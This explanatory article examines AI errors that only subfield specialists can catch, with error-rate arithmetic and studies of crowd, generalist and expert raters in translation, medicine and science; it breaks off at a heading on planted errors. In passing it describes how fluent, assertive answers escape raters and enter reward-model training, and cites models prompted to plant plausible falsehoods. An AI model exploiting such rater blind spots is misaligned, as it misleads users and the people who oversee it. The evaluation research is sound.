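# AI errors that only narrow specialists can detect, and how to sample for them

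## What a specialist-only error is

A specialist-only error is one that reviewers outside the relevant subfield have almost no chance of noticing. The sentence reads well and the reasoning is coherent, so only someone trained in that subfield knows the claim is false. The usual way to measure how often an AI language model is wrong is to have people read what it writes, which works for mistakes a careful reader can see. The reviewers who miss specialist-only errors are mostly generalist reviewers, who are educated and careful but have no training in the subfield, and crowd raters, who are paid reviewers recruited online, usually without subject qualifications.

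In November 2026 an X user claimed in a widely shared post to have used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to identify 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, looked into the claim in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). A colleague, the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, looked at a few of the claimed errors in papers he knew and shared his analysis with Durrett.

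The first error on the list concerned *The Origin and Evolution of the Galaxy Mass-Metallicity Relation* (2015), by Ma, Hopkins, Faucher-Giguère and colleagues. Heavier galaxies tend to contain a larger proportion of elements heavier than helium, and the paper's abstract reports simulations that "agree reasonably well" with that observed pattern from more than eleven billion years ago to today. The AI objected that the agreement depended on mixing calibrations, which are methods for estimating a galaxy's heavy-element content from the brightness of certain lines in its spectrum. Different calibrations give different answers for the same galaxy. The AI offered instead a "correct" claim that relied heavily on one calibration, PP04.

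Torrey knew that astrophysicists in this area generally avoid relying on any individual calibration, because they know how uncertain each one is. This knowledge was missing from the published list of errors. He thought the claim that the simulations match the observations was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so the mistake was in the AI's output and not in the paper. He had no obvious reason to defend the claim, since he is an author of one of the papers critical of it.

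An outsider would have had trouble seeing this. Mixing calibrations can produce false agreement, and a good referee might well ask about it. The objection fails because of a working habit of the field, which someone who read only the 2015 paper could easily miss.

Torrey looked at a handful of the 872, picked for familiarity, so his reading does not show how many are false. Durrett believes many are the AI's own errors. That may be right, but estimating how many would take a random sample and more specialists.

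The same exercise can go well when the person running the model is also the specialist. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in research areas of personal interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, checked each flag before publishing and found all five mistakes real. Five flags is a very small sample, though, and a mathematical proof is easier to settle than a dispute over calibrations.

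### Error rate, sensitivity and specificity

The *error rate*, p, is the true share of outputs in a batch that contain an error. *Sensitivity*, s, also called recall, is the share of real errors that a given kind of reviewer flags. *Specificity* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the material as much as on the reviewer. A chemist may catch most errors in chemistry but miss nearly all errors in tax law.

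For that reason, auditors often divide outputs into *strata*, groups that they sample separately, such as all answers on one subject at one level of stakes.

Suppose a reviewer reads N outputs. Of these, N·p contain an error, and the reviewer flags a fraction s of them. The other N(1 − p) are correct, and the reviewer wrongly flags a fraction (1 − specificity) of those. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives the error rate that the reviewer reports:

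**reported rate = s·p + (1 − specificity)(1 − p)**

This equals p only when the reviewer is perfect, or when missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 200 contain an error, so p is 2%. Half of these errors are ordinary and half are specialist-only. A generalist reads every answer and catches 60% of the ordinary errors (a figure assumed for easy arithmetic) but none of the specialist-only ones, so their sensitivity over all errors is 0.3. If they never raise a false alarm, they flag 60 answers and report an error rate of 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate.

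False alarms can hide the shortfall. With a specificity of 99%, the generalist also flags 98 of the 9,800 correct answers, for a total of 158 flags and a reported error rate of 1.58%. At a specificity of about 98.6%, there are 140 false alarms and 200 flags in total, so the reported rate is exactly 2%. That matches the true rate, even though 140 of the 200 flagged answers are correct and the generalist has missed 140 of the 200 wrong ones.

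The natural response is to hire more reviewers. The table shows the effect of doing so if the generalists work independently, each has a specificity of 99%, and one flag from any of them counts.

| Generalists reading every answer | Ordinary errors found (of 100) | Specialist-only errors found (of 100) | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 98 |
| 2 | 84 | 0 | 195 |
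| 3 | 94 | 0 | 291 |
| 5 | 99 | 0 | 480 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 937 |

Each new reader catches 60% of the remaining ordinary errors, so that column rises quickly and levels off near 100. The specialist-only column stays at zero because none of the readers has any chance of catching those errors. Requiring a majority vote would reduce false alarms but would not catch them either. The process still appears to work to the people running it, because the reviewers all agree in passing the specialist-only errors, and the number of real errors found levels off as it would if few were left.

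Zero is an idealisation. If each generalist has a 2% chance of catching a specialist-only error, the column changes, but it still takes 35 independent readings of an answer to reach even odds of catching the error in it. By then, the same 35 readers have wrongly flagged about 2,900 correct answers, and someone who knows the subject has to sort through them.

Correcting the reported rate for imperfect sensitivity fixes this only if the sensitivity figure covers specialist-only errors. Auditors often measure sensitivity with seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the review material. If a generalist writes the seeded errors, they will all be ordinary ones, and the test will show a sensitivity of 0.6. Dividing the reported 0.6% by 0.6 then gives an estimated error rate of 1%, which is half the true rate but looks reliable because it has been corrected.

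Averages over strata can mislead in a similar way. Suppose all 100 specialist-only errors are in a stratum of 1,000 answers on a single subfield, with no ordinary errors. One in ten answers in that stratum is wrong, but the generalist with perfect specificity reports no errors there.

The false-alarm half of the formula can also be the larger one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in which faculty and graduate researchers from each subfield reread the questions, the reference answers and the models' responses. In most of the audited cases originally graded as wrong, the fault was in the reference answer, the grader or the question. After the experts corrected reference answers and repaired or dropped flawed questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%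 on a physics subset of the test Humanity's Last Exam. Its error rate therefore fell from 52.7% to 21.3%, though not over exactly the same questions.

According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), the physicists reviewed 250 answers marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, about one in twenty. If that ratio held on the Humanity's Last Exam questions, the model's remaining error rate would be around 3 to 5%, well below 21.3%. So either the 250 answers were not typical of every benchmark, or "genuine physics error" excluded some kinds of wrong answer. Either way, specialists mostly cleared the model on these tests, and graders without their knowledge had been overstating its errors.

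*Precision*, which is easy to confuse with specificity, is the share of flags that turn out to be real errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of its flags and put its precision at 83.2%, which means that about 263 were real errors. This figure indicates how far to trust a flag, but not how many mistakes the checker missed or what fraction of sound material it wrongly flagged. Precision also depends on the error rate. The generalist above, at 99% specificity, has a precision of 38% (60 real flags out of 158), and would have a lower one in a batch with fewer errors, even when reading in the same way.

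### Three reasons for a miss

A reviewer may miss an error for want of knowledge, for want of checking, or because the item never reached that reviewer at all.

Some errors go unnoticed because the reader lacks the knowledge to see them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned an AI system about papers they had written. One question concerned "BVI noise". In the study of aircraft noise, BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which happens when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left behind by another blade. The system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed monopole terms, when this kind of noise involves dipole terms (both are standard types of sound source in acoustics). The mistake is hard to spot because boundary value problems are a common topic in mathematical physics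 and the answer was consistent with its wrong premise. More time or care would do little to help a reader who has never met the term, so the answer needs to be checked by someone who knows it.

*Having the knowledge but not checking.* In a later stage of the same study ten more scientists read answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a list of questions about specific kinds of error. The system often made up parts of citations, such as author names, journal titles and page numbers. On the free reading one scientist out of ten noticed this, and only by chance, on coming across a mistake in the scientist's own name. With the list in hand most of them found such errors, although the paper is inconsistent about the number: eight in its table, five named in its text. Nobody is better placed to check a citation to a paper than the person who wrote it. These readers needed a prompt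 to look, and a checklist supplied one at almost no cost. (The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small model and by now an old one, so the study is a guide to how experts read and a poor guide to how often current models invent references.)

One of the five flagged papers was a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez, who reports having wondered for some time whether a calculation in the last section was entirely right. The AI found a mistake in the proof of a theorem in that section.

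Specialists can miss an error because they never see the output that contains it. The post about astrophysics described an audit of 50,000 papers. As Durrett points out, that audit covered shallow matters such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and it found very little. Only 659 papers, about 1.3%, got a detailed check, and the first 200 of those were the most cited. The audit could not have found a physics error in any of the other papers, however good the reader. Torrey also saw only a few of the 872 claims. Preventing this kind of miss requires a sampling plan that sets which outputs go to which reader, and how many.

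Mixing up these three problems wastes money. A better sample doesn't help a reader who can't recognise the error, and hiring a specialist doesn't help much if the specialist skims, as even specialists do. All three problems can also affect the same answer. An answer on rotor noise may not be sampled, may be sampled but sent to a chemist, or may reach an acoustician who never opens the reference.

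### Who does the rating

Developers use human ratings in both training and evaluation. In training, a rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In evaluation, raters grade a sample of outputs or compare two versions of a model, and the developer uses the results to decide whether the new version is an improvement. In both uses, the rating reflects only what the rater could see, so if a generalist reads and likes an answer that contains a specialist-only error, it goes into the data as a good answer.

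Developers can seldom catch a specialist-only error. Their training is mostly in machine learning and software, while the model answers questions on rotor noise, probate law and the dosing of children's medicines, so on all but a few subjects they are generalist reviewers. Researchers who evaluate machine-written text often do without outside experts too. In a survey by van der Lee and colleagues, cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only 28% of the studies used domain experts.

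Martin-Boyle and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reader directly. Two scientists and a model developer each labelled what was wrong with the system's answers, over 68 questions in all. They produced 49 distinct labels, of which 20 were common to both sides, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The 15 can't be read as the number of errors the developer missed, because these are counts of labels and some of the scientists' labels were compliments such as "accurate". The two sides still clearly differed in focus, with the developer writing about how well the system extracted information from text and handled different formats, and the scientists about scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead. On a question about the trial runs of a microphone array, the developer noted that crucial information was missing. The scientist specified that the answer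 had left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array, so only the scientist's note would let anyone correct the answer.

Anthropic's *vibe physics* gives an idea of how much work full specialist attention takes. In it, a physicist describes steering Claude Opus 4.5 through one theoretical physics calculation for a single paper in the physicist's own field. This took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, and the physicist found domain expertise "essential for evaluating its accuracy".

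## How well crowd raters and generalists catch domain errors

The best measurements of the gap between specialists and other readers come from translation. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems by human judgement, so researchers can take outputs already scored by one kind of rater and give them to another. The gap is probably smaller in translation than in most fields, because crowd raters can at least read the language of the translation, while they might not be able to follow an answer on, for example, rotor noise.

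### Translation

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) reused the news texts from the 2020 campaign, with 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked the errors in ten translations of each text, some by humans and the rest by machines. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment. Most major errors carried a penalty of five points, and most minor ones a penalty of one.

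The resulting rankings were quite different from WMT's own. WMT's crowd raters had ranked a professional human translation from Chinese last of nine. The translators ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. They gave it 3.62 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation.

Some of that reversal came from a difference in tasks. For Chinese–English, WMT's crowd raters had compared each output with an English reference translation rather than with the Chinese source. But Freitag and colleagues also gave crowd workers and a separate group of professionals the same task, scoring the segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) with the source text alongside.

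| English–German version | Crowd score | Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Heavily paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The two groups nearly agree about the best human translation, but the crowd scored every machine system more than a point higher than the professionals did. Raters who were merely generous would have raised all the scores by a similar amount. These raters were generous mainly to the versions with more errors in them, which is how people would score if they didn't see the errors. (The pattern is weaker for Chinese–English, where the crowd scored human translations about 0.75 points higher than the professionals did and machine translations about a point higher.)

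Some kinds of error are also harder to catch. In Chinese–English translation, the professionals classed 42% of the errors they marked as mistranslated words or phrases, and rated 72% of those as major. A mistranslation can be good English, so finding it requires checking the Chinese and knowing how the phrase should have been translated.

Crowd raters also marked down good work. Linguists had produced the paraphrased version by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could. The crowd ranked it below two of the machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easy to rate. WMT's own English–German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, also marked the paraphrase down, ranking it last of ten.

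In 2017, Castilho and colleagues compared crowd workers with professional translators across 11 languages and found the crowd workers too accepting. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), the crowd workers rated machine output higher than the professionals did, both for fluency and for preserving the meaning, and changed very little when asked to correct it. The proposed explanation is that people without training in translation don't notice subtle differences and tend to leave a sentence unchanged when it is hard to fix.

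This leniency affected a 2018 announcement by Hassan and colleagues that their system translated Chinese news as well as professional humans did. The claim rested on ratings by "bilingual crowd workers", and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that the announcement gave no details of the workers' linguistic expertise.

Professional translators can also miss errors when they see sentences in isolation. When Läubli and colleagues showed them single sentences from the same texts, they had no significant preference on accuracy, choosing the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%. One machine-translated article called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Even a trained reader can't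 spot that inconsistency after seeing only one of the two sentences.

### How much of the gap is knowledge

Professionals usually also get more time, so comparing them with crowd raters mixes the effects of knowledge and effort. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) partly separate the two. They compared the errors that official WMT raters marked in English–Russian translations from the 2024 campaign with those marked by two new groups. One group was in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with verified advanced English who were not required to have a degree or experience in translation. The other was 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview.

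| | Official WMT raters | In-house bilinguals | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Of these, major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Share of the professionals' errors also marked | 21% | 52% | (all) |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

If the professionals' marks count as the truth, the official raters had a sensitivity of 0.21. They missed about four errors in five.

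The in-house evaluators (middle column) followed nearly the same procedure as the official raters but spent more than four times as long and found five times as many errors. They also marked almost as many major errors as the professionals did, though the two groups may not have marked the same ones. Much of the official raters' shortfall therefore probably came from haste or weaker language skills, and a careful bilingual can replace a translator for some purposes. Still, the in-house group missed about half of the errors the professionals marked.

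This design can't show more than that because the professionals worked under a different marking scheme, earned twice the hourly wage and took much longer. Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people try every scheme. The professionals' list is also incomplete. They marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house group marked, and the rest must be a mix of false alarms and errors that the professionals missed.

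Because the official raters missed errors, they also had more trouble telling systems apart. On the campaign's main score, their ratings put seven of the eight translations in a single group with no significant differences among them. The professionals' ratings split the eight into seven groups.

### What the evaluation campaigns changed

WMT has since moved towards trained raters who mark individual errors. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 15 language pairs. The organisers describe the raters as professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied. Professional translators or linguists handled pairs such as English–Korean, English–Estonian and English–Japanese. Six pairs, including English–Russian, were rated by what the organisers call a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers who had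 performed well on a commercial platform. On English–Ukrainian, two such raters spent about 23 seconds per segment, and segments averaged roughly 100 words.

The WMT organisers also chose the kinds of text (news, social media, speech, fiction and dialogue for most language pairs) partly so that people without subject expertise could judge them. This suits a contest in general translation, but it excludes the texts most likely to contain errors that only specialists can detect, such as patents, contracts and medical leaflets. A high WMT score is therefore not evidence that a system translates those texts well.

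For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have raters judge several translations of a text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested this with professional translators working from English into Japanese. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. An error in one translation helps the rater see the same error in another. But raters marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. This may not matter for ranking systems, since the rankings became slightly more stable, but it would matter for estimating an error rate, because raters can become more consistent without becoming better at detecting errors.

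The older results on who translates best are out of date. In 2020, professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. The professionals in Popov and colleagues' study judged the two best machine systems more accurate than the human translator, who still wrote more natural Russian. The finding about raters is less dated, because the errors that remain in a strong system are the ones that quick readers miss. AI evaluators may take over part of the work. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes one that finds translation errors about as well as human experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

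### Medicine

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) recruited 60 people online in the UK, 30 with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one, and gave both groups the same answers to 500 health questions. The questions came from three existing datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the answers, usually under instructions to include something plausible but false. About three-quarters of the answers in the full collection were wrong in this way. Three people from each group read each batch of 50 answers, with two hours per batch.

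The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts ("wrong" and "sound"). Each F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the questions | Medical experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| MedicationQA (consumers' questions on medicines) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
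| LiveQA (consumers' questions to a medical library) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

These scores hide what the laypeople got wrong, but on HealthQA the other published figures allow a rough reconstruction. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.75 for laypeople, so the two add up to 1.50. Their accuracy was 0.67. If three-quarters of the sampled answers were wrong, as in the full collection, then

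**0.75 × sensitivity + 0.25 × specificity = 0.67**

and the two equations together give a sensitivity of about 0.59 and a specificity of about 0.91. The same calculation for the experts gives 0.78 and 0.90. Laypeople therefore raised hardly any more false alarms than experts did. They let through about 41% of the wrong answers, and the experts let through about 22%.

These numbers are hard to apply to real use for several reasons. The false statements were often glaring. One answer, for example, blamed pneumonia mainly on cold air and eating too much dairy. Laypeople would presumably catch far fewer errors of the kind that only a chest physician could see. The experts were general medical graduates, not specialists in each question's subject. They reported checking answers against reference works such as UpToDate and the NHS website, some of which are open to anyone, so part of their advantage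 may have been knowing where to look.

The labels are also less certain than they seem. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between experts and the intended labels (a score of 0.83, where 1 is complete agreement), but experts were right only 59% of the time on LiveQA. These figures conflict, so either they come from different exercises or one is wrong. I would put more weight on the gap between experts and laypeople, which appears in all three sets, than on any single score.

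### Programming, law and science questions

Programmers can miss errors in a chatbot's answers even though they can run code, which ought to make errors easier to find. Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, analysed ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a separate user study, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. The 52% error rate is out of date because it describes a chatbot from 2023, but better models may have increased the share of errors that readers overlook by making fewer obvious mistakes.

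The evidence for law is less direct. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 laypeople. When participants didn't know the source of legal advice, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer, though they could tell the two apart at better than chance when asked. The experiments don't measure how many legal errors laypeople miss, because the model's advice may have been sound. The results do mean that a layperson's preference can't replace a lawyer's check.

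The hardest test of generalists is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, with similar training in a different field, answered 34% correctly, even though they had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

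Each question had four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to k = 12%, so under this simple model an able scientist from the wrong field knew about one answer in eight after half an hour of searching. A score of 65% corresponds to k = 53%.

GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer with a web search, so the 34% applies to deliberately difficult material, not to science in general. Checking an answer also differs from producing one, because the checker has a worked explanation to test. That explanation can help, but if it is fluent and wrong it can also mislead. AI models have since outscored both experts and non-experts on GPQA. Non-experts who review the models' work on such questions are checking answers they could not have produced.

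### Developers

Läubli and colleagues asked two professional translators and three natural language processing researchers who were native speakers of Chinese to rank three English translations, one human and two machine, of 299 Chinese sentences. In scores calculated from these rankings, the translators put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of the better machine translation, a significant difference. The researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant even though they supplied more than half of the judgements. Five people is a tiny sample, but the researchers saw less of a difference than the translators did despite working in the field that develops these systems and reading the source texts in their first language.

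In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers they had found but not yet published. OpenAI posted its model's attempts and at first thought six were likely to be correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians, the company concluded that one of the six, the attempt at the second problem, was wrong. Six attempts are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen. OpenAI had also consulted experts before its first assessment, so its developers weren't relying only on their own reading.

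### What non-specialists go by

A reader who can't check a claim has to judge it by something else, such as how assertive it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked crowd raters to mark the errors. Raters perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The paper also found that overall preference scores, where a rater says how good an answer is, give too little weight to factual accuracy.

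Hosking and colleagues' result matters for choosing the question as well as the rater. It suggests that how confident an answer sounds also affects raters when they are asked to mark factual errors directly, so replacing preference scores with error marking may not avoid the weakness of those scores.

Length and polish have a similar effect. Kabir and colleagues rated 77% of ChatGPT's answers as verbose, yet participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because they were comprehensive and well written. A person who writes fluently and at length about a subject has usually studied it, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

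### Where pooled lay judgements are good enough

Several studies, including two on translation that Läubli and colleagues cite, have found that crowds can match more qualified raters. Callison-Burch reported in 2009 that the combined ratings of bilingual crowd workers were "very similar" to those of system developers, who are not professional translators either. Graham and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the crowd could evaluate systems if someone controlled the quality of the ratings, but their study used systems from 2012, whose mistakes were much easier to see.

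In a newer linguistics study, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to sort uses of "they" in Reddit comments into three categories: a group, an unspecified person, or one particular person. Each annotator labelled 48 comments after reading a 250-word explanation. Crowd workers without a background in linguistics were right 69.0% of the time, and those who had declared expertise in English language did no better, at 68.5%. A small group of local linguistics students averaged 80.8%, but their lead was not statistically significant. When Hartmann pooled the self-declared experts and the students and took the most common answer for each comment, accuracy rose to 86.2%.

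Majority voting strengthens whichever way individual raters already lean, so it helps when most of them can see the right answer. If 11 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. Nearly every generalist leans towards passing a specialist-only error, so pooling their votes doesn't help catch it.

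Pooling votes also helps less when voters make the same mistakes. Hartmann's typical comment had roughly ten voters with an average accuracy of about 70%, but their pooled votes were less accurate than the 92% in the example. Annotators shared some of their mistakes. The instructions said to count "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators labelled them as generic, perhaps because they reasoned from the rest of the explanation or from the singular verb. More voters of the same kind would have repeated that mistake.

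Pooling worked on this task because every annotator spoke English well, the explanation fitted on a page, and the surrounding discussion could be opened with one click. The annotators mostly had the knowledge they needed already or could get it in a few minutes. News translation meets those conditions less well as translation systems improve, and GPQA's questions don't meet them at all.

Hartmann's results also suggest that self-declared expertise on a platform may not match what the buyer needs. The self-declared experts had ticked a box for skills in "English language", which Hartmann had taken to mean linguistics but many of them probably understood more loosely. The most accurate annotator in the study, at 95.7%, was one of the local students, whom Hartmann had recruited for their performance in linguistics classes.

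## How often specialists miss errors and disagree

Reviewers with the right training also miss errors, and they missed most of them in the most detailed recent measurement, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). In that study, people checked chatbot answers to medical questions, and other reviewers then decided which of the suspected errors were real. On average, one person reading an answer once caught 21% of the errors that medical experts later confirmed. The medical professionals among these first readers caught 12%.

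### Answers on cystic fibrosis and children's infections

Three language models wrote the 541 answers, which covered cystic fibrosis and childhood infectious diseases, including practical matters such as the cost of care. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote its 140 answers under instructions to slip in a factual error. Cecil and Freedman split each answer into sections at the line breaks and analysed the sections that contained a factual claim.

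In the first-pass review, eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers marked sections as right or wrong. Most sections had several readers. The readers disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously reported an error in only six.

Next, an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade text, here OpenAI's GPT-5) checked the same sections for errors and flagged 389 that no first-pass reviewer had marked.

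The last step, adjudication, covered those 402 and 389 sections and 43 others. In most of the 43, GPT-4.1 was supposed to plant an error but nobody had found one. Twenty-one general practitioners, recruited online, first judged the sections from what they already knew. They then read the comments from the earlier reviewers and the AI judge, and could change a verdict of "no error" or "needs research". Separately, 156 fact checkers searched for published evidence on the same 834 sections. The general practitioners' final verdicts identified an error in 692 sections, and the fact checkers' in 596.

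The table scores each kind of reader against the general practitioners' verdicts.

| Reader | Had to look up a source | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | No | 12% | 80% |
| Students | Yes | 22% | 89% |
| AI researchers | Yes | 37% | 90% |
| All first-pass reviewers | Varied | 21% | 87% |
| AI judge | No | 71% | 90% |

First-pass reviewers were usually right when they flagged something, so their main failing was missed errors. About 40% of the sections turned out to contain one. A reviewer who catches 21% of those, with 87% precision, reports an error rate of about 10%. (The 40% is no guide to current chatbots, because the set included planted errors and answers from small models.)

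The AI judge's score depends heavily on the list of errors used to grade it. If Cecil and Freedman had stopped after the first pass and trusted only the sections on which all reviewers agreed, 2% of the judge's flags would have counted as correct, compared with 90% after adjudication. The 71% sensitivity is somewhat inflated because the judge's own flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs with GPT-5 and with a Gemini model, typical sensitivity ranged from 59% to 74%, depending on the model and on which panel's verdicts were treated as correct.

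### Why the medical professionals caught the least

The most likely cause is that the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could work from memory. A doctor working from memory may accept a plausible figure that someone checking the guideline would see is wrong.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the students followed the same rule as the AI researchers and still caught far fewer errors. The groups also read different sections, which weren't randomly assigned, so some groups may have had easier material.

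Many of the errors in this study probably weren't specialist-only, because any careful reader could have found them with a search engine. The adjudicators were general practitioners, not cystic fibrosis specialists, so everyone may have missed errors that only such a specialist could see. About half of the sections were never adjudicated because nobody had flagged them, so any errors in them are missing from the count. A first-pass reviewer therefore probably catches less than 21% of all errors.

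Two other features of the study make the reviewers look worse than they were. Reviewers were told they need not verify references, yet the general practitioners could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. And when the general practitioners reconsidered a section after reading the comments, they were told to assume the comments were correct. About 85% of their final judgements were "error", including 20 percentage points from judgements that changed to "error" at this stage. Even if all the changed judgements were wrong, and first-pass reviewers had flagged none of those sections, the reviewers' sensitivity would rise only to about 27%. The fact checkers had to find their own evidence, and their judgements gave first-pass reviewers a sensitivity of 20%, almost the same as the unadjusted figure from the general practitioners' judgements.

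Many of the missed errors were serious. Before seeing any comments, the general practitioners said in 35% of their judgements that the section contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

Cecil and Freedman then tried the method on MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that experts had already checked. The AI judge flagged 65 sections that the experts had passed, and medical adjudicators confirmed an error in 51 of them. One error concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Others were trivial, such as whether the procedure involves stirrups. The experts had used a narrower definition of error, so not all 51 were mistakes on their part.

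### How far specialists agree

Two general practitioners judged the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them. This is hardly better than chance, because about 89% of all their verdicts were "error". Two people who each said "error" 89% of the time without reading anything would agree on about 80% of sections:

**0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.80**

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.05. The fact checkers agreed with each other 67% of the time. Both panels saw only disputed or suspicious sections, so they would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones.

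HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. Physicians decide whether a response meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. Because they judged that 77% of responses overall met the criterion, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance alone. HealthBench's developers had earlier reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%.

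Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing details could reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because such problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

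Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Whether reviewers judge whole answers or single sentences makes a clearer difference. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians assessed 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as whole answers and sometimes one sentence at a time. Agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This scale corrects for chance differently from Krippendorff's alpha, so the values aren't comparable. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 for whole answers to about 0.3 for sentences, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest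 of the answer. Agreement on whether an answer disclosed risks was low under both methods. Judging sentences took nearly eight minutes per answer instead of four, but ratings based on three sentences closely tracked those based on six.

Whole-answer ratings can also hide errors. In Cecil and Freedman's data, most of the longer answers with a perfect average rating had an error in at least one section.

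High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they catch most errors. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass reviewers agreed with each other 85% of the time but missed about four in five errors. When they agreed, it was nearly always that a section was fine.

### Planted errors in peer review

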